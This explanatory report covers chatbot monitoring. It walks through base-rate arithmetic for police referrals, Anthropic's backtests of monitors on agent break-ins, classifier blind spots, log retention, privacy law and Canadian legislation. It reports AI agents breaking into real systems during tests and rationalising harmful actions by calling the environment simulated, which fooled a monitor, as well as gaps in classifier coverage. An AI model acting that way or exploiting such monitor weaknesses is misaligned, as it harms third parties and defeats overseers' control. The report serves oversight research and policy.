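In an invented example, a sign appears in the chats of 80% of future attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, and one user in 10 million is a future attacker. A provider with 100 million users would then have 10 future attackers, 8 of whom show the sign, and about 100,000 other users who also show it.

| | Future attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| All users | 10 | 99,999,990 |
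| Users who show the sign | 8 | about 100,000 |

About 100,008 people show the sign and eight of them are attackers, or one in 12,500. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

chance of being an attacker, given the sign = (0.8 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.0000001 + 0.001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.00008

The sign is 800 times as common among attackers as among other people, yet it still leaves about 12,500 harmless people for each attacker.

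The example assumes a fairly strong warning sign. Its rate of 0.1% among everyone else is close to the weekly rates OpenAI estimated for distress, but 80% is well above the 46.5% that Peterson and colleagues found for leakage of any kind. Their database includes 101 mass shooters from 1999 to 2019, which is about five a year in a country of roughly 300 million people, or one person in 60 million each year. The odds that someone showing the sign would go on to kill would therefore be lower than in the example for mass shootings alone, and higher for killings of a single person, which are far more common.

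If all attackers showed the sign, instead of 80%, the odds that a person showing it is an attacker would improve only to one in 10,000. They would improve to about one in 126 if the sign were instead a hundred times rarer among everyone else. But re-auditing an attacker's account helps only with the rate among attackers.

A second sign can help a lot, but only if it adds new information. Suppose another sign has the same rates and is independent of the first within each group. About 6.4 of the ten attackers and 100 other people would then show both signs, so one in 17 people with both would be an attacker. Two violent messages from the same angry evening are not independent, and the second may add almost nothing. Because the police file on Van Rootselaar came from outside the chats, it would probably have been more informative than another violent fantasy.

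### Whether low odds can justify a referral

A supporter of more referrals can accept all of this and reply that one in 12,500 is high enough. People leave a building when the smoke alarm goes off, although it is nearly always burnt toast, because leaving is cheap and a fire can kill them. On the same reasoning, a referral is worth making when

chance of an attack × chance that the referral prevents it × harm of the attack > harm done by the referral

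Suppose one in 12,500 people referred to police would otherwise carry out an attack, and a referral would prevent one in four of those attacks. Police would then have to follow up 50,000 referrals to prevent one attack. If that attack would have killed eight people, they would save one life for every 6,250 referrals. That seems worthwhile if each person gets a friendly phone call, but much more doubtful if each gets armed officers at the door.

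With 100 million users, the provider would refer about 100,000 people, and police would prevent two attacks and save 16 lives. If each case took two hours of police time, the work would occupy about 120 officers for a year, which many governments would gladly pay for. But if one visit in 10,000 killed or seriously injured someone, that would be ten people, nearly all of them harmless. The case for referring everyone therefore depends heavily on how the visits go, which the provider can't control.

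The assumption that one referral in four works is also hard to defend if the response is mild. A phone call harms an innocent person less than a search does, but it is less likely to stop someone determined to attack. Police with 100,000 new names would also have less time for each, so the share of attacks they prevented would probably fall as referrals increased.

The response can be mild or severe. In Virginia, 84% of students who went through a threat assessment were able to stay at their school, and most received some discipline along with counselling or other support. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody. As an intermediate response, California courts can temporarily bar a person from having guns. *Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order* covers 683 such cases from 2016 to 2019, 97 of which involved threats of a mass shooting or threats against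 several people. But 76.3% of the people concerned had a gun, and almost a third had used or displayed one unlawfully or recklessly, so these cases usually rested on much more than what the person had said.

The low-odds argument works better for steps a provider can take itself. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI plans to have ChatGPT respond more cautiously with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs. An unnecessarily cautious answer does little harm, even if 12,500 people receive one for each attacker. A reviewer should need much stronger evidence before making a police referral. If the public would tolerate 100 mistaken referrals for each real attacker, the reviewer would need evidence from the whole account that an attack is about 125 times as likely as the sign alone suggests.

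OpenAI appears to be selective already. At ChatGPT's 2025 size, a sign as common as the one in the example would apply to about 800,000 people, while 200 referrals a quarter comes to 800 a year. Either its reviewers must be looking for something much rarer, or the classifiers must be sending them only a small part of what users write. Anyone who argues after an attack that OpenAI should have reported the attacker's messages is also proposing that it report everyone else who wrote similar messages, and should estimate how many people that is.

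## What re-audits show about the blind spots of monitoring classifiers

The most detailed backtests published so far are Anthropic's, from September 2026. The company ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of three of the four break-ins its archive searches had found. The transcripts were of agents taking cybersecurity tests, not of customers' conversations. The tests were deliberately run without the usual safeguards, so the backtests estimate what the monitors would have done if they had been on.

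### Four monitors and three break-ins

Anthropic tested four kinds of monitor:

- The cyber classifiers stop users of its public models from getting help with attacks.
- Auto mode, part of the programming tool Claude Code, checks each action Claude proposes and denies it if it matches a blocking rule.
- The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with a set of instructions, followed by a filter.
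- The live blocking monitors stop an agent that tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

Anthropic wrote that the live blocking monitors "reliably" catch the behaviours in these incidents, but gave no rate. It was more specific about the other three.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Unreleased research model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber classifiers, turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
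| Auto mode, actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, actions flagged | about 1% | about 50% during the attack | incident caught, no rate given |

The cyber classifiers did best, but they would have stopped almost any exercise of this kind. All three versions that Anthropic tried raised an alarm on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because they described a hacking exercise. The figures in the table come from a separate run on the actions alone. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the public internet. A single flagged turn ends a session, so a customer attempting such an attack would have struggled. But the result doesn't show that the classifiers can distinguish an attack on a real company from a harmless exercise.

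When auto mode denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the user has to decide whether to allow the action. If denials were independent, three in a row would come after about 7 actions at Mythos 5's denial rate, about 11 at Opus 4.7's and about 3,100 at the research model's. Real denials come in clusters, so these figures are rough, but they show why Anthropic counts two of the three incidents as caught. Anthropic thinks the research model's run may have looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

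A recorded transcript can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked, so Anthropic restarted the models from the point of a block. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone and continued its reconnaissance. The research model rarely resumed its attack. Anthropic ran too few of these tests to say how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got through.

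### When the text explains the danger away

The offline monitor failed on the most serious of the three incidents. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor therefore classified the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

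Whether flagging 1% of actions counts as a miss depends on how flags are handled. At that rate, the monitor would flag ten actions in a run of 1,000, and a reviewer who opened any of them might have understood the rest. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the monitor would probably not have flagged the incident.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would have made it miss the research model's incident, so it would not have been a safe fix. The monitor flagged that incident because the model eventually noticed that it was harming a real company and wrote this in its reasoning. It flagged none of the instructions, tool calls or results, perhaps because they did not show that anyone had come to harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, which neither version would have done alone. This takes more computing and presumably raises more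 false alarms, which the backtests did not count.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, and the same excuse came up in all the harmful runs. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of those, it seemed to treat the whole environment as fake. In the rest, it seemed to treat the computers as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors. This time the environment really was simulated, but a monitor that accepts such statements would have had a reason to pass every harmful run.

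Chatbot users give similar explanations when they say that a violent plan belongs to a novel or a role-play. Most of them are telling the truth, so a classifier that ignored the explanation would wrongly flag many crime writers. If it always accepted the explanation, it would miss anyone who lied. One compromise would be to score each conversation with and without the user's stated purpose. Staff could then read the conversations that score high without it and low with it. Separating out a user's explanation would be harder than separating out a model's reasoning was for Anthropic, because the reasoning sits in its own part of the transcript, while the explanation may run through every message.

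### Signs spread over a long record

A classifier that scores messages one at a time can miss a pattern even when it scores every message correctly. Suppose ten remarks are each twice as common among people planning violence as among everyone else. None would justify a flag alone, but if they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In practice the evidence they provide will overlap a good deal, so the true multiple is smaller, but a classifier that never combines the remarks will still miss the pattern. The photograph in the Raine complaint that scored 0% for self-harm is a small example, since the surrounding messages made clear what it showed.

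Long conversations also make false alarms more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, a harmless conversation of 100 messages has about a 63% chance of at least one flag. To bring that chance down to 1%, the provider has to cut the error rate to about one in 10,000 harmless messages. Providers usually do this by raising the threshold for a flag, which makes the classifier more likely to miss mild remarks that matter only as part of a series.

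Giving a monitor the whole conversation history provides more evidence, but also exposes it to whatever misled the person or model under review. In the Mythos 5 incident, fresh copies of the model recognised a real system far more readily than the original, whose history included the false statement that it had no internet access. A provider therefore has reason to score both the single message and the full record, and to review cases where the two scores differ widely.

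Run length was also a blind spot in Anthropic's pre-release tests. The runs behind the incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the company is now adapting those tests to include runs of thousands of turns.

### Thresholds that keep the workload down

Anthropic had monitors that would have stopped the break-ins, but did not use them in its cybersecurity tests because they flag too much there. That decision was reasonable at the time, since a test of hacking ability is useless if a classifier stops it at the initial instructions. The mistake was putting so little in the classifiers' place. Before August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

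If Anthropic had reviewed one transcript in ten (an invented figure), each of the three incidents confined to a single run would have had a 10% chance of being included. The Opus 4.7 incident, which took place in four runs, would have had about a 34% chance.

Reviewers who face too many flags can also dismiss valid ones, so a problem the classifier caught may still go unfixed. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, faster than its systems could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each environment the monitors flagged. The company later found that reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false positives, which kept faulty environments in training longer than they should have been. During a freeze of about a month in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and put them back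 only after repairing them.

These were training tasks, not conversations with people in danger, and Anthropic doesn't say how many flags were wrongly dismissed. Much the same thing would happen in a queue of chats, though, because a reviewer who has correctly rejected nine flags in a row has good reason to expect the tenth to be false too. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more accurate. Improving accuracy matters more, because stricter criteria alone will make the queue longer.

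### Languages, formats and groups that classifiers handle badly

A classifier tends to do worse on material missing from its training examples. Anthropic saw an early sign of this in 2024 when it compared the results of its enforcement classifiers with those of Clio, a tool that groups conversations by subject so that staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. The classifiers had missed some rule-breaking material in conversations about translation. They had also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with ordinary security questions, and players of Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers have changed a great deal since then, so these particular mistakes don't describe the current versions.

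In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, along with a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black people, roughly two and a half to four times the 9.7% to 15.5% it missed for the other groups.

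This gap would barely show in the average recall if images tagged as Black made up a small part of the test set. Similarly, a provider that reports one recall figure for all its users can overlook a language in which its monitoring barely works. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the breakdown, and note that nobody can say whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers don't publish similar breakdowns. They also doubt that American racial categories are the right way to divide images.

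Even these figures may be too favourable. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with data from past cases held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. Somebody had already found every abuse image in those cases. The test would therefore include few images of the kinds that people and software have always overlooked, which makes it a poor measure of how well the classifier detects them. A provider that tests a threat classifier on old flags and police reports has the same problem.

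### Traffic that nobody watched

The largest blind spot in Anthropic's recent disclosures was a gap in classifier coverage, rather than an error in a classifier's judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, citing the company's August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not protect the platforms where outside contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each.

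A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Anyone reviewing Anthropic's old flags would have found none from these platforms and could easily have taken that as a good sign. The transcripts had survived, so the company could review them directly.

It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors and other users had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get a model to misbehave so that its makers can fix it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

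Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, about 8%. Even if none of the 30 was a problem, up to about 35 of the 378 could have been, at 95% confidence. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have served their purpose. Such a person's questions would have looked most normal in red-teaming transcripts. "This was a test" is usually a true explanation, as is "this is a novel", but both need checking because they can be false. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have taken a few people a few days.

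The Next Web also reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model, and used it outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the access the same day. Linking accounts is harder with a key than with a personal login because the record identifies the key, which several people may be using.

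Anthropic's internal monitoring also had gaps. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the company could not confirm its view of what had happened in one Risk Report incident involving a bypassed permission because it had no monitoring record to check. At the time, offline monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents, and in September that the monitoring covered nearly all of that use.

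Improving the classifiers would not have helped with any of this. A provider can look for such gaps by comparing the number of conversations its models served in each product with the number its classifiers scored, and investigating any product where the second number is much smaller. That check needs no access to the text of conversations, and it should have exposed the contractor platforms within days. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other such gaps exist.

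### What two detectors can show about each other

OpenAI compared its new image classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. The company estimated that switching to the new one would cut the number of flagged images by 48% but still catch about as many abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive, which follows from the first estimate. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images to find 100 abusive ones, the new one would flag 520 to find 100, and the share of flagged images that are abusive would rise from 10% to about 19%.

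This is a real gain in positive predictive value, because reviewers look at half as many images and still find about the same number of abusive ones. It is not a gain in recall, and the comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools missed.

In a hypothetical example, both tools find the same 100 abusive images. Each tool has caught about 95% of the abusive images if the uploads contain 105 of them, but only 10% if they contain 1,000. Reviewers would see the same flagged images in either case, so agreement between the tools doesn't show whether they catch nearly all the abusive images or miss most of them. Capture-recapture can estimate the total from the overlap, but only by assuming that the tools make their mistakes independently.

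That assumption is more believable for some pairs of detectors than for others. According to Tech Policy Press, some detectors are trained on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator because possessing the real images is illegal in most cases. The combined kind can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. One detector of each kind should share fewer mistakes than two trained on the same collection.

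Two tools that each find 100 abusive images may have found different ones. If they had only 60 in common, replacing the old tool with the new one would lose 40 abusive images that the provider used to catch and gain 40 others. The images that only one tool flagged are the most useful to study, because each one confirmed as abusive is a known miss by the other tool. Before retiring an image or text classifier, a provider could run it alongside its replacement for a month and review the items that only one of them flagged.

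Results also differ between companies. In early trials reported by Newsroom America, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. These rates measure different things, and the companies probably had different users and thresholds, so the gap doesn't show that the classifier worked better at fal. Other providers shouldn't assume that either rate applies to their own traffic.

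### How much a backtest can prove

A monitor could catch all three incidents and still have poor recall, because three is a very small sample and all came from one partner's exercises. One that catches only 37% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

A monitor that engineers build after an incident will usually catch that incident. Anthropic wrote and deployed its live blocking classifier in the month after it disclosed the three break-ins, and in September it reported that its blocking monitors catch them reliably, as expected. The results for the cyber classifiers and auto mode are more informative, because Anthropic had not built those for this kind of failure. The offline monitor's miss is the most trustworthy result, since the company had no incentive to produce it.

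A fairer test uses incidents the engineers did not know about. One such incident, the break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6, came to light only in August, but the published rates leave it out. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's testing. Anthropic could also run its monitors on the simulated replication. At an 82% rate, Mythos 5's 150 runs include about 123 harmful ones to measure recall and 27 without severe harm to measure false alarms. Those transcripts are artificial, but they far outnumber the real incidents.

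A classifier that tested well may also become less reliable over time. A model in training can learn to avoid whatever a monitor penalizes, so Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in training to keep it from rewarding evasion. People also change their behaviour after being blocked.

Using a model to monitor related models adds another weakness, because they may make the same mistakes. Anthropic's offline monitor runs on Opus 4.8. In a separate experiment, researchers placed several models partway through the incident transcripts, as if they had taken the earlier actions themselves, and asked whether the systems involved were real. On the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 acknowledged this least often, in 0% to 22% of answers, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in about 65% and 79%. The model Anthropic chose as a monitor was therefore one of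 the two most likely to accept the excuse that the systems weren't real, which the monitor was supposed to reject.

The experiment suggests a shared error but doesn't prove one, because reading another model's transcript is a different task from continuing it, and Opus 4.8 flagged half of Mythos 5's actions once the reasoning was removed. Anthropic could test this by giving the same transcripts and instructions to Mythos 5.1 and to another company's model. Anthropic says it will make the offline monitor more robust to biased reasoning, and has meanwhile added another classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

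Models are not always lenient toward other models. Before publishing its Risk Report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to look for omissions in the report. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. But finding fault with a document when asked is easier than noticing, unprompted, that another model's stated belief is convenient.

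### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) relied partly on monitoring to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In METR's October review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

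METR's reviewers based their criticism of the monitoring on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After seeing these examples, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is consistent with Mythos 5's complaint about the redacted incident, although the two reviews may refer to different incidents. Outsiders can't check either judgement. Published examples of monitoring probably make it look somewhat better than the full set would, even if Anthropic had good security reasons for each redaction.

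METR did not test the monitors itself. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it only on the internal version of the report. They agreed to the review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic's feedback, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

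Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism of its monitoring. Its own September backtests, published six weeks before the review, support part of that criticism, since they showed that the offline monitor missed the worst of the three incidents. In the company's favour, the Risk Report describes its monitoring in mid-July, before the live blocking monitors and most of the wider coverage existed. METR's judgement may therefore now be too harsh or too favourable. Anthropic monitors more of its traffic than it did then, but its models have also become more capable, and METR's reassurance depended mostly on the models' limited capabilities.

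## What re-review costs in privacy and how to reduce it

Wider monitoring, larger samples and routine re-reading of old flags would find more missed signals, but they also mean keeping or opening more of users' private conversations. A provider can weigh this loss of privacy more easily if it counts the conversations it stores for longer, those a model scans, those a person opens, and the people its staff identify by name or wrongly report.

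In a hypothetical search after an attack, a provider looks through 50 million stored conversations, 500 of which contain similar threats. A first model scans everything, catches 90% of the threats and wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000. A second model checks the marked conversations, keeps 90% of the real threats and discards 90% of the false alarms. People then read the conversations the second model kept.

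| Reader | Conversations read | Real threats among them | Read per real threat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First model | 50,000,000 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Second model | 50,450 | 450 | 112 |
| People | 5,405 | 405 | 13 |

Without the second model, staff would open 112 conversations for every real threat instead of 13. The second model filters out about 45,000 harmless conversations, so staff never open them, but it also filters out 45 real threats, or one for every 1,000 harmless conversations. That trade is much harder to accept for threats to kill than it would be for spam.

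If staff then misjudge 2% of the 5,000 harmless conversations they read, they will wrongly report 100 people, about a fifth of everyone they report. The table also leaves out the people whom users write about. A man who describes his former wife's depression to a chatbot exposes her medical history, and she never agreed to the provider's terms.

A machine scan intrudes much less than a human reading, because nobody learns anything about users whose conversations the model doesn't flag. But the first model in the example flags 50,450 conversations as possible threats, more than 99% of them wrongly. If the list of flagged conversations leaked, it could do more damage than many of the conversations themselves. The provider can reduce this risk by deleting each flag once staff have cleared the conversation and keeping only the totals, though an outside auditor could then no longer check the staff's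 decisions.

### Deleting logs and keeping them

Providers can re-audit only the logs they keep, but a stored log can leak, a court can demand it, and the provider may find another use for it. The main providers handle this tradeoff differently, and they revise their terms often. Their published terms in late 2025 were roughly as follows.

| Provider | Ordinary consumer chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Zero retention |
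|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer where security or the law requires it | For approved business customers |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to five years if the user allows training | Up to two years, and seven for the classifier's scores | For approved business customers |
| Google (Gemini app) | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours if the user turns history off | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers see, detached from the account | Cloud customers can apply to opt out of abuse logs |

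Anthropic has since required business customers to accept storage of their conversations if they want its most capable models, which makes zero retention harder to get.

Thirty days is short compared with the delays in known cases. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar eight months before the attack. Anthropic learned in August about a break-in that an agent had carried out in January during internal testing. If either company had deleted its records after a month, it would have had nothing to review.

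Keeping flagged chats longer than unflagged ones is sensible for privacy, but it makes later estimates of what the monitoring missed unreliable. A sample of unflagged chats drawn a year after the event contains only those that users did not delete, and someone planning violence has more reason than most to delete theirs. The provider can avoid this by reviewing a small random sample every month, before deletions take effect, and keeping only the counts.

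Ezell and colleagues propose a compromise for AI agents. Developers would store complete inputs and outputs for a default period and extend it if investigators needed more time. They would keep logs longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent can make purchases or views material about weapons. The logs would include timestamps, location data and anonymised user identifiers, and incident reports could include redacted versions. A limited retention period should work well for a fraudulent purchase, which the cardholder will probably notice within weeks, but less well for a harm that takes most of a year to surface. Location data can also identify a person even after the developer removes their name. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a customer has zero data retention, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse by these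 customers.

### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The copyright litigation between OpenAI and the New York Times shows how a stored log can be used for a purpose its writer never imagined. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving output from certain accounts the two sides had agreed on.

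OpenAI and the news outlets also disagreed about how many logs the outlets' lawyers could see. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, while the Times wanted 120 million. The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), and left out business customers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI warned that keeping logs for longer, especially deleted chats, would create new risks of a breach.

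OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, and on 7 November 2025 ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identities removed. In December she refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

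In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the news outlets asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its data for their content, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. At the start of November 2026, the parties were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide some or all of the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

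OpenAI's rejected proposal would have exposed far fewer people. But OpenAI, the defendant, would have run the search itself, and the other side would have seen only the conversations it found. The same trade-off arises when a provider searches its own archive after an attack, because the most private method is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

Reviewing the full sample would probably intrude heavily on users' privacy. About one in 300 Claude conversations in the study by Sharma and colleagues showed signs of severe vulnerability. If the rate were similar for ChatGPT, the 20 million logs would include around 67,000 such conversations. Removing names helps, and a protective order limits who may read the logs and why, but people describe their jobs, towns and illnesses in detail, which can still identify them. In 2006, New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from search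 queries that AOL had released without names.

### Re-reading under European, Canadian and American law

A provider usually collects a conversation to answer it, but re-reads it after an attack for a different reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on factors such as how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how sensitive the data are, and what could happen to the people concerned. The re-reading must also be necessary, so a provider should use a less intrusive method if one would work.

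A provider that told users from the start that it reviews chats for safety can defend a later safety review fairly easily. It would have more trouble if it re-read the same chats to train a product or prepare for a lawsuit. A narrow search, such as re-reading 2,000 old flags, is also much easier to justify as necessary than scanning 50 million conversations on the chance of finding something similar.

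Canada's federal privacy law allows organisations to use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. In May 2026, four Canadian regulators applied this test and its provincial counterparts to ChatGPT (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). They accepted that using people's chats to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 served a legitimate need and was proportionate, but three of the four found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, partly because many users probably did not realise that human trainers might read their conversations. The regulators also found that OpenAI had released the models without a finished retention policy. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised clearer notices, including a notice to signed-out users that their chats may be reviewed and used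 for training.

The investigation did not cover safety reviews, but its reasoning applies to them too. Even with a good purpose, a company needs to tell people how it will use their conversations, and a notice about training doesn't mention that staff may re-read last year's messages and report them to the police. The law does have an exception that lets a company disclose information to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens life, health or security. *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported* quotes this exception in a discussion of Tumbler Ridge and argues that its drafters had clear-cut crises in mind, not the uncertain signs of danger found in chats. The exception covers disclosing a threat that staff have already found, but it gives much weaker support for opening thousands of conversations to look for one.

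In the United States, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches restricts the government, not private companies. A provider can therefore mostly search its own logs for its own reasons, subject to privacy statutes and its own promises. But if the government demands or closely directs the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, and a defendant could then ask the court to throw out the evidence it produced. This is one reason the US law that requires providers to report child abuse material does not require them to look for it.

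Whether a provider has read a conversation or only scanned it can also affect whether police need a warrant to read it. In *United States v. Wilson* in 2021, Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to look at them. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result in a similar case the year before. A provider that sends police a classifier's output without reading the conversation may therefore protect the user's privacy from its staff but weaken a later prosecution.

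Canadian courts apply a related test, roughly whether a private search would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. Because Solomon asked for OpenAI's promised review of old flags, anyone the company reported to the RCMP as a result could argue that the search was really the government's. The argument might fail, since a minister is not a police officer and OpenAI was already reviewing its criteria. JCCF (2026), a Canadian advocacy group, argues more broadly that responses to Tumbler Ridge may breach the right against unreasonable search. A provider that routinely re-reads its old flags under a rule it has already published would be in a stronger position than one that waits for a government to ask.

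### What Canada has proposed since the attack

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill covers large chatbot services as well as social media and would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, the main act would not require companies to search their services proactively for harmful content, although regulations could require tools that block uploads of child sexual abuse material.

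The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. They would apply where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing another person's death or serious injury. This is much looser than OpenAI's test because it requires only a suspicion of a risk and doesn't include the word "imminent". The Commission could write stricter guidelines within that wording, and it would have to take privacy into account.

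Chatbot companies would also have to disclose any criteria they use for notifying police, the number of notifications, and the agencies that received them. That would fill several gaps in OpenAI's referral figures. The public version would omit the circumstances of each notification, and companies could leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information.

Under the bill, accredited researchers could apply for access to some of the data behind a company's safety report, but not to conversations between users and a chatbot. They could therefore check some of the counts but could not read a sample of conversations to estimate what the monitoring missed. The bill would also require social media companies that take down content inciting violence to preserve it for a year and then, in most cases, destroy it. It has no equivalent rule for chatbots. Such a rule would have kept Van Rootselaar's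 June 2025 messages available until after the attack and set a date for deleting everyone else's.

The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the minister responsible, Marc Miller, referred to Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill before a parliamentary committee in late November. The committee had one day of public testimony left and will consider amendments in the new year.

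Two other bills would change what happens to chat records. Bill C-22 would make it easier for police to obtain a subscriber's identity and would let regulations require companies to retain metadata (records about communications, not their content). The House of Commons limited part of the committee's review to 30 minutes, then passed the bill on 18 June and sent it to the Senate, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026). Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, would replace the federal privacy law for businesses. It had reached only second reading in the House by the summer, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026).

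### Michael Geist's objection to mandatory reporting

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes making chatbot companies report more users to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot tells people and requiring a company to monitor what people tell the chatbot. Nearly everything people write now passes through some company's computers, so he expects a reporting standard for chatbots would spread to email, text messages and stored documents. A low standard could also send police to the homes of harmless people. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot.

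He would instead make companies publish their standards for escalating a case and report each year how often they disclose information to the authorities. If the standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He also thinks OpenAI should be judged on its process and whether it followed that process, which is close to asking whether it missed a signal under the rule in force.

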